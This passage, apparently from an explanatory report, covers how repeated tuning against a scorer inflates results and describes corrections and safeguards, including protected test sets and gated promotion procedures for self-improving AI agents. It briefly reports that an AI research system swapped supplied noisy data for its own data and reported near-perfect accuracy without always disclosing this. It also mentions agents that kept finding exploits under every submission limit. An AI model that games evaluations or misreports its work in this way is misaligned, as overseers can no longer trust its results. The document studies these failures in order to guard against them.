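In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove that this estimate is too low on average whenever n is above one and the scores vary, because the same trial can appear more than once among the n draws. Their unbiased version averages the best score from every possible group of n different trials. The weight on v_i becomes the number of ways to choose the other n − 1 trials from the i − 1 lower ones, divided by the number of ways to choose n trials from B.

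For the planner's five new seeds, the two methods give these estimates:

| Seeds tried | Expected best, Dodge and colleagues | Expected best, Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| 2 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 81.8 | 83.0 |
| 5 | 82.3 | 84.0 |

The last figure in the unbiased column is the highest observed score, since there is only one way to choose all five trials. It is right on average but very noisy, so the earlier rows are more informative.

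Which method looks better can depend on the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random configurations of two programs that judge the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression, a simple method, had the higher expected best score for fewer than ten trials, but a neural network overtook it with more. They also estimated how much tuning some published results had taken. The original paper on BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a text, had reported neither the number of trials nor the computing time. They estimated that the expected best score matched the published one only after 55 trials, or about 18 days on a graphics processor.

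Tang and colleagues show that the bias can reverse such a comparison. In a simulation with 25 trials of each of two document classifiers, the original formula on average ranked the wrong one higher when n was between 20 and 25. They also tested the bootstrap, a common way to put margins of error on these estimates. With 50 trials recorded, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

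Both versions assume the trials are independent draws from the same distribution, as in random search. In the planner's log, only the five seeds meet this condition, because the developer chose every other change based on earlier scores. Dodge and colleagues call manual tuning the least reproducible kind of search, since another developer would make different choices. They recommend that developers who tune manually at least report the number of trials and how they chose them.

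Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials. The later *REFORMS* checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) has researchers describe in detail every model they trained.

### A correction from finance

Investment analysts have the same problem when they test trading strategies on past prices. Their usual score is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. An analyst who tests enough worthless strategies will eventually find one with a high ratio. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) propose a correction for this and for returns that are not normally distributed.

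The calculation starts with the best ratio that luck alone should produce:

SR_0 = √V × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

N is the number of independent trials, and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. Z⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The part in square brackets approximates the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The deflated ratio then measures how clearly the observed ratio, SR, exceeds this benchmark:

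DSR = Z[(SR − SR_0) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²)]

Z is the cumulative normal distribution and T is the number of returns. The skewness s is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis k is high when extreme returns of either kind are common. A result of 0.95 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance.

An online tutorial, *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), gives the example of a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, or five years. The strategy is the best of 100 trials whose annual ratios have a variance of 0.5, and its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The table below shows the formulas' results for this example, calculated with daily ratios. Only the number of trials differs in the other rows.

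| Trials counted | Best annual ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Above 0.999 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| 46 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.64 |

The strategy fails the usual threshold when all 100 trials are counted, but it would pass easily if the analyst reported only ten. Longer price histories allow more trials. According to an article from the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, which Donoho (2020) used in a guest lecture, the best of 45 independent and worthless strategies should have an annual ratio of about 1 with five years of data.

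The formula doesn't transfer directly to the planner because it assumes that every strategy is equally worthless and attributes the whole spread between trials to luck, whereas the planner configurations really differed in quality. In the earlier example of twenty configurations fixed in advance, the scores averaged 75 with a standard deviation of 5, so the formula gives an expected best score of about 84 from luck alone, and the winner's 84 would be no evidence that it was better than the rest. Using only the 3.5 points of spread due to luck lowers the benchmark to 81.5. The shrinkage formula is more useful here because it estimates how much of the winner's lead is real.

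Neither correction removes verifier error. A trading simulation that leaves out the cost of buying and selling will overrate strategies that trade often, no matter how accurately the analyst counts the trials.

### Writing the plan first

Researchers who use Vaccaro's preregistration template record much of the same information before an experiment begins. They give the exact model version, the settings and the full text of every prompt, and say how they will treat refusals and malformed answers. If a language model will score the results, they also give its version and instructions. They list all the prompts and models they intend to compare and commit to reporting every one. If the design depends on early results, they write the rules in advance, such as adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%.

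In one field, researchers report their pilot history: how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Vaccaro offers this field as an answer to the objection that people can search widely and then register only what worked. Researchers can still lie, but a false statement in a dated public record puts their reputation at risk. A log kept at the verifier or model provider would also let others check the statement.

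*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* questions the benefit of registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. Anyone can rerun a cheap experiment with other prompts, but reviewers seldom have time to do so. Publishing the code does not solve this either, since it normally covers only the version that worked.

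Vaccaro created the 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment by combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On a scale where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check.

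Some of that range must reflect real differences between models and questions, so it doesn't measure luck. Vaccaro offers it only as an illustration. But a reader who sees three results needs to know whether the researcher planned three or chose them from thousands.

### Evidence that records help

Luo and colleagues tested whether logs make faults in AI-generated research easier to find. They built four sets of 200 projects, one for each kind of fault, and half the projects in each set contained the fault. A language model judged each project, either from the finished paper alone or from the paper, logs and code together. Adding the logs and code raised its overall accuracy from 51.4%, about the same as guessing, to 74.0%.

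| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Of these faults, selection by test score is the closest to unreported tuning. With the logs, the auditor found 67% of the cases, up from 32% without them, but it raised a false alarm on 27% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had this fault, only about a fifth of the auditor's warnings would be correct. Where the systems had produced too few faults, the team inserted some by hand and edited the logs to match. These may be easier to find than real ones.

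In the same study, Luo and colleagues gave the systems test data with 20% or 30% of the labels randomly flipped, so accuracy should have been at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its twenty runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or data of its own, and its papers did not always disclose this. The researchers could see the problem because they knew the highest accuracy to expect, but an ordinary reader would need the code or logs to detect it.

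Medicine has a longer record of evidence about registering trials in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and named their main outcomes in advance, but had registered none of the earlier trials.

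Registration may not be the whole cause, because other things changed at the same time. Later drugs may have been less effective, for instance. Tougher comparisons are an unlikely explanation, because the share of trials that used a placebo barely changed. The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Kaplan and Irvin point out that almost half the trials might have reported a success if their main outcome had not been fixed in advance.

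The later success rate of 8% also comes from a small sample. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. That review did not compare registered trials with unregistered ones.

Registering a study seems to achieve little if researchers don't also specify the analysis. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues studied 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024). The results of registered and unregistered studies had similar distributions. But Brodeur and colleagues found significantly less p-hacking in registered studies that had a complete analysis plan. Researchers who write complete plans may be more careful anyway, so the plans may not explain the whole difference.

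For the robot team, a complete plan would specify when the team will stop tuning, how it will choose the winner, and which fresh run will supply the reported score. A log without such a plan still lets readers count the trials, but the team could choose afterwards whether to report the average over all the chores, the average without a few "broken" ones, or the share of chores finished.

AI companies could provide the same information in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. For each safety test, a card would state how many versions of the model the developers scored, whether they changed the training in response, and whether they saw individual failures. In the earlier example of choosing systems with a test, readers would need these details to know whether a system that passed was 50% or 17% likely to be good.

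### What logs miss

Developers do some tuning without running the verifier. A developer might type a prompt into a chat window, read three plans, dislike them and reword the prompt before running a trial. The developer is choosing by their own judgement, so this doesn't inflate the simulator score through luck, but they may have learned to recognise plans that score well in the simulator.

The prompt or settings in a log's first row can come from a much longer search. Suppose the robot developer copied the initial prompt from last year's project, which had run 60 trials against the same simulator. The new log has twenty rows, but 80 trials shaped the result. If the parent field of the first row points to the old project's log, a reader can count all 80. Earlier trials are harder to count for default settings in public software, which strangers may have tuned for years. Dodge and colleagues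 acknowledge that it is often impossible to measure how much past experience has narrowed the range of settings that researchers try. They suspect that both intuition and heavy tuning contributed to BiDAF's published score.

Developers may also know the verifier's weaknesses before the first trial. Someone who helped build the simulator knows that seated people never move, and could write a prompt that exploits this without running anything. A language model trained on a benchmark's questions or scoring code has a similar advantage. In either case, a complete log could contain a single trial with a high score, and correcting for the number of trials would not change that score.

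## Limiting what tuning can exploit

A developer who keeps a complete log can still keep tuning until the score looks good. To limit this, a team can fix some choices before the first trial, show the developer less of each score, or evaluate the finished configuration with chores and a verifier that were not used in tuning.

### Fixing choices in advance

Seeds are the easiest choice to take away from developers. The team lists five seeds before the first trial, runs every configuration with all five and reports the average. The robot team's last five trials would then have counted as one, with a score of 78.4 and a standard error of 1.6, and nobody could have picked the score of 84. The rule requires five runs per configuration, and it doesn't stop developers from exploiting small prompt changes. A trivial edit, such as an extra comma, can change the plans much as a new seed does, so a developer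 who tries twenty such edits can still find one that scores well by chance.

Averaging over paraphrased prompts closes most of that gap. For benchmarks, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend scoring each model over several prompts, or at least publishing how much its score varies between them. If the planner's score had a standard deviation of 3 points across paraphrases, the average of ten would have a standard error of about 1 point, but would take ten times as many runs. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's instructions averaged fewer than eight words, though, and a planner's long prompt would be harder to paraphrase without changing its meaning. The average doesn't describe the robot's behaviour unless the robot picks one of the ten paraphrases at random for each chore. Rewording the text around a sample plan also won't remove a bad habit that the planner learns from it.

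The team should also write down which score will decide the winner, on which chores, and what happens in a tie. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, show how hard it is to catch a biased choice afterwards. They study explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if you had earned more". Many such explanations usually exist for one decision, so a bank can pick one that doesn't reveal that its model uses gender.

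In one experiment by Hinns and colleagues, the explainer claimed to choose explanations that changed the fewest facts about a person, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the full code found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but eight of the first hundred revealed the deception. An explainer can also look at all the explanations first and then announce a criterion that favours the preferred one. Hinns and colleagues conclude that fixed procedures are a better safeguard than later detection. The robot team's choice of a winner is a simpler problem, but the team could also pick its criterion last.

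A fixed rule still lets the team keep the best of twenty scores, so that score will still be partly luck. If the rule turns out to be bad, the team can change it, but should draw new chores before using the new one.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to stop participants in a competition from learning about the test through small changes in their scores. It works as follows, with scores between 0 and 1 and a step size η chosen in advance:

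1. Score the new submission privately.
2. Compare its score with the best score released so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and release it.
4. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

Scores can rise by a full step only about 1/η times, so most submissions reveal nothing except that they failed to beat the best. This keeps the tree of reachable configurations small. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step size, the displayed score is very likely to stay within a constant multiple of

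(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the true quality of the best submission so far, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. On an ordinary leaderboard, where the guessing attack's gain grows like √(k/n), going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the possible error by ten. The same increase raises the Ladder's bound by at most 26%. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant multiple of √(log k / n), even if participants choose all their submissions in advance. The Ladder's bound shrinks more slowly than this as data accumulate. Halving it takes about eight times as many test items, against four times for the theoretical minimum.

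The right step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. This version compares the new submission with the previous best item by item and releases a score only if the average gain exceeds one standard error. This is a lenient significance test, since a useless change would pass about 15% of the time, but it was enough to defeat the guessing attack because random submissions rarely set a new best.

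They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with only a few changes in the top ten. This suggests that the method does little harm to an honest competition. But the participants had seen ordinary scores while they worked, so the replay can't show how they would have done with less feedback.

With a step of 5 points, the Ladder would have worked badly for the robot developer on the same twenty trials. The first score, 71, would have appeared as 70. The 77 would have appeared as 75, and after that only a score above 80 would have counted, so the bug repair, at 79, would have looked like a failure. The lucky seed, at 84, would have appeared as 85. The Ladder limits how much luck can accumulate over many trials, but it can still accept a single lucky score and miss a real improvement smaller than the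 step.

Extra accounts are another weak point. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), when one participant holds several accounts, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten developers or agents who share their findings should therefore share one Ladder.

### The reusable holdout

A developer often has practice data to inspect freely and wants to know whether a result on them holds elsewhere. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe an algorithm, Thresholdout, that answers this question repeatedly with the same protected data. For the planner, it would need practice chores and protected chores drawn from the same kinds of home:

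1. Set a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget for the number of times the algorithm may report a discrepancy.
2. Score the configuration on both sets of chores.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold plus a little random noise, return the practice score. The developer learns only that the scores roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, return the protected score with some noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
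5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The noise prevents the developer from working out how any single protected chore affects the answers, as in differential privacy. To answer m questions to within τ, with a probability of at most β that any answer is further off, the number of protected items has to be on the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

where B is the budget. The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so a large protected set can support an enormous number of them as long as few reveal a discrepancy.

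Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on 10,000 random features and labels that were unrelated to each other. A simulated analyst picked the 500 features that seemed most strongly related to the label, kept only those that showed the same relationship in the holdout data, and combined them into a classifier. When measured on the same holdout data, the classifier's accuracy appeared to be over 63%, although no method could do better than 50%. The overfitting disappeared when the analyst could access the holdout data only through Thresholdout. In a second test, where 20 of the features were weakly related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

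With the constants in the proof, a small team would need about 23 million protected chores to get the guarantee for twenty trials, with a budget of five, 95% confidence and accuracy to within 5 points. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not intended for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 holdout items and a less cautious setting. But a team that followed the experiment would no longer have the proof's guarantee. For twenty trials, a bound based on counting the configurations that the developer could have reached requires far fewer chores.

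### Capping the number of questions

Competitions usually limit how often participants may submit. Blum and Hardt call this a poorly understood heuristic, and the Anthropic agents described earlier kept finding exploits under every practical limit. A cap is more useful when it also limits how much the answers reveal. Dwork and colleagues' second algorithm, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no and caps both the number of questions and the number of yes answers. The team therefore asks questions that will rarely get a yes, such as "Does this configuration beat the best so far?"

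The table compares these controls using the formula for the tree of reachable configurations. It assumes 1,000 protected chores and shows, with 95% confidence, the most that luck could shift any score.

| What the developer learns from each trial | 20 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of chores completed | 26 points | No limit |
| Yes or no | 9.4 points | 59 points |
| The Ladder's answer, with a 5-point step | 12 points | 23 points |
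| Yes or no, stopping at the third yes | 7.4 points | 11 points |
| Nothing until the end | 5.8 points | 7.3 points |

A plain yes or no gives a better limit than the Ladder for twenty trials, because the Ladder sometimes releases a score. The Ladder is much better for an agent that runs a thousand trials. Stopping at the third yes gives a good limit in both cases, but the developer may have to stop while the planner is still improving.

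None of these limits holds if the developer also sees which protected chores failed, or starts the count again under another name.

### Promotions without scores

The first of two relevant papers from autumn 2026 applies this idea to AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code or training procedures. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a procedure called REUSE:

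1. The agent proposes up to K new versions of the system. It can study a set of development data in as much detail as it likes.
2. A separate program runs each new version and the current one on the same protected tasks, and counts only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails.
3. The program calculates how likely coin flips would be to give the new version that many wins. If the probability is low enough, the new version passes.
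4. The passing version with the largest gain replaces the current one. The agent learns which version won, if any, but sees no scores.

"Low enough" depends on how many histories could have led to the comparison. In round t, after p promotions, each comparison gets an error allowance of

α × [1/(t(t+1))] × [1/((p+1)(p+2))] ÷ [C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where α is the total allowance, usually 5%, and C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in a promotion. Half of each allowance goes to the coin-flip test and the other half to a lower bound on the size of the gain. Over every possible history, the allowances add up to no more than α. With 95% confidence, then, every promotion in the whole run is a real improvement in the expected score.

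The test becomes stricter as the search goes on. Suppose the robot team used REUSE with 1,000 protected chores and one new configuration per round, and the old and new planners had different outcomes on 20% of chores. By Sun and colleagues' approximation, the test could reliably detect a gain of about 4.5 points in the first round. In the twentieth round, after three promotions, the gain would have to be about 8.9 points for the test to detect it reliably.

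Sun and colleagues tried several promotion rules on a program that classifies types of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to the program. A promotion counted as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 examples that no rule ever used. These are the results of 30 runs with 2,000 protected examples:

| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in all runs | Final gain in true accuracy |
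|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best score if it improves | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Significance test at 5% for each change | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Same test, with 5% shared equally among all 1,600 possible changes | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

Nearly a fifth of the promotions under the first rule were false, but that rule ended with the same true accuracy as REUSE, so the false promotions evidently did little lasting damage. They matter more when someone has to vouch for each change, or when a harmful change could hurt someone before a later change offsets it.

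The error allowance only partly explains why REUSE did so much better than the equally strict rule in the third row. Under REUSE, the agent first improves a draft on the development data and submits it only when it is clearly better there. In a variant that tested one candidate on the protected examples in every round, the agent earned only one promotion per run, so much of the benefit seems to come from good development data and from waiting to submit drafts until they are clearly better.

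In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues weakened the screening by shrinking the development set to 500 examples and lowering the bar for submission. REUSE then rejected all nine submissions that brought no improvement. Without the protected test, there were six false promotions in ten runs. But the guarantee applies to the expected score, so a habit that the scorer always overrates counts as a real improvement.

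### Freezing the planner and testing it once

The most direct way to separate tuning from judgement is for the team to freeze the prompt, settings, model version and code, record their hash, and only then draw new chores. Because the team chose the configuration before anyone knew the new chores, luck on the old ones can't raise its score. This works even if the team ran hundreds of trials and logged none of them.

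New chores don't change how the simulator treats seated people, so the team also needs a held-out verifier. How much that helps depends on how similar its errors are to the simulator's. In the earlier example of twenty configurations, the winner's score included 1.44 points of persistent verifier error. If a second verifier's errors have the same spread and a correlation of r with the first's, its score for the winner will be too high by 1.44 × r points on average. That excess is zero if the errors are unrelated, but 1.15 points if the correlation is 0.8, in which case only 0.29 points of the original error shows up as a difference between the two verifiers. A second simulator trained on the same videos may therefore agree with the first because it makes the same errors. A test with a real robot and people who sometimes stand up is much less likely to share the simulator's mistake about seated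 people.

The second autumn 2026 paper turns this separation into a full procedure for agents that update themselves. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes the following steps:

1. Freeze the update, along with the measures and pass marks.
2. Compare it with the current version on fresh cases, using the everyday evaluator.
3. On a separate fresh sample, compare the everyday evaluator with a more trustworthy reference, such as human experts who don't know which version they are judging. This shows how much the evaluator overrates the update.
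4. Subtract that overrating and a margin for chance from the measured gain. Accept the update only if what remains exceeds the pass mark, no protected ability has declined too far, and fixed requirements such as access permissions still hold.
5. Release it to a few users first, with conditions for stopping set in advance.

The protected abilities are compared with a fixed earlier version, because a series of small tolerated losses could otherwise add up. For the planner, the distance it keeps from people would be an obvious one to protect. The error allowance also shrinks with each update, in proportion to 1/j² for the jth update, so that a team can't keep submitting worthless updates until one passes.

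Lonkar tested the statistical part in a simulation, not on a real agent. Each of 3,000 campaigns had ten updates, about half of them harmful. Harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10, but the evaluator scored every update 0.25 too high. Without step 3, at least one harmful update got through in 2,997 campaigns. The other three probably had no harmful updates, since about one campaign in a thousand would have none. With step 3, no harmful update got through.

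Lonkar then made the calibration cases unrepresentative, so that the evaluator seemed to overrate updates by only 0.05. At least one harmful update got through in each of the 3,000 campaigns. A robotics team would make this mistake if it calibrated its simulator on empty rooms and then used the robot in occupied ones.

Calibration also takes a lot of work. In Lonkar's planning example, detecting a gain of 0.10 above the pass mark takes 16,913 test cases and 67,651 calibration cases for the first update alone. If the reference were a real robot that took ten minutes per chore, running the old and new planners on that many calibration chores would take about two and a half years. By the same formulas, comparing the two planners directly on the robot, without the simulator, would take about 4,200 chores, or two months. Calibrating an everyday evaluator saves work only if its errors vary little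 from case to case and the team uses a formula that takes advantage of this.

### Reusing an expensive test

New test cases are often so costly that developers want to reuse the old ones for the next version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to consider this in its recommendations for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images. *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) includes a section on reusing test data, in the part about how well the software performs on its own. It also has sections on the study population, the reference standard and scoring.

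A robot team could organise its own test plan under the FDA headings. The entries on the right are examples for the planner, not FDA rules.

| Heading in the guidance | What the robot team might write |
|---|---|
| Study population | Which homes and chores the test covers, and how the team draws them |
| Reference standard | What happened on a real robot, as recorded by an observer who doesn't know which planner is running |
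| Scoring | How an outcome becomes a number, including unfinished chores |
| Test data reuse | Each chore serves in one final test and then joins the practice set |

A team that can't meet the strict requirement in the last entry could reuse some chores if developers never see them and learn only whether the planner passed. The team would then have to count each pass-or-fail result the developers receive, as REUSE does.

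### Developers who need to see failures

Sun and colleagues' experiment is a good answer to the main objection to this secrecy, which is that developers need to see failures, such as the bug in trial ten, to repair them. Their agent saw its accuracy on the development data and its error rates on 14 subsets of that data, and it matched the best true accuracy of agents that also saw the protected scores. Bertran, Roth and Wu's explorers likewise did as well when they learned only whether they had set a new best.

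For simulated chores, then, the objection is fairly weak, because a simulator can cheaply generate separate practice chores for the developer to study.

The objection is stronger for rare failures and real robots. A dangerous plan may appear only once, possibly on a protected chore. If the robot nearly hits somebody, the developer has to see the recording. The team should release it, move that chore to the practice set, and treat the repaired planner as a new configuration that needs a new test. Lonkar's procedure similarly stops treating a sample as fresh for an update once its result has influenced that update.

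Hiding results can also make verifier errors harder to find. A developer who sees only "new best" won't see the robot pass close behind someone's chair, and so has no reason to wonder what would happen if that person stood up. The developer should therefore watch both successful and failed plans on the practice chores.

### A combined procedure for the planner

The robot team could combine these controls as follows:

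1. Before the first trial, write down the selection rule, the five seeds and a limit of twenty trials. Keep the cap of 16 plans per chore.
2. Tune on practice chores, with full access to plans and failures.
3. For each trial, ask the simulator whether the configuration beats the best so far on 1,000 protected chores. Show only yes or no, and stop at the third yes.
4. Freeze the winner and record its hash.
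5. Draw 300 new chores in homes that the team has never used. Let the simulator choose among the 16 plans as usual, then run the chosen plan on a real robot with safety precautions. An independent observer scores the result and records any harm.
6. Report that score, whatever it is. If the planner fails, repair it and repeat the test on new chores with a smaller error allowance. Under Lonkar's schedule, a total of 5% would give the first test 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%.

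Step 5 provides nearly all the evidence. Steps 1 to 3 mainly keep the team from wasting an expensive test on a planner that scored well in the simulator by chance. A team with little time should shorten Steps 1 to 3 first.

If the frozen planner passes the first test and harms nobody, then at an ordinary 95% confidence level, its true average score is at most 7.1 points below the measured one, and it causes harm in less than 1% of chores. Both bounds hold no matter how many trials the team ran, including any it forgot to log or inherited from last year's project. They apply to homes and chores like those in the sample, as judged by the observer.

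They don't show that the planner is safe enough to sell. Three hundred chores are too few to distinguish a harm rate several times higher than 0.16% from 0.16% itself, the ceiling that a reader might calculate from "best of 16". To show that the rate is below 0.16%, the robot would need to complete about 1,900 chores without harming anyone. The test also can't detect harm that the observer misses, such as slow damage to a floor. If the language model's provider replaces the model with a new version, the team has a different configuration and has to run step 5 again.
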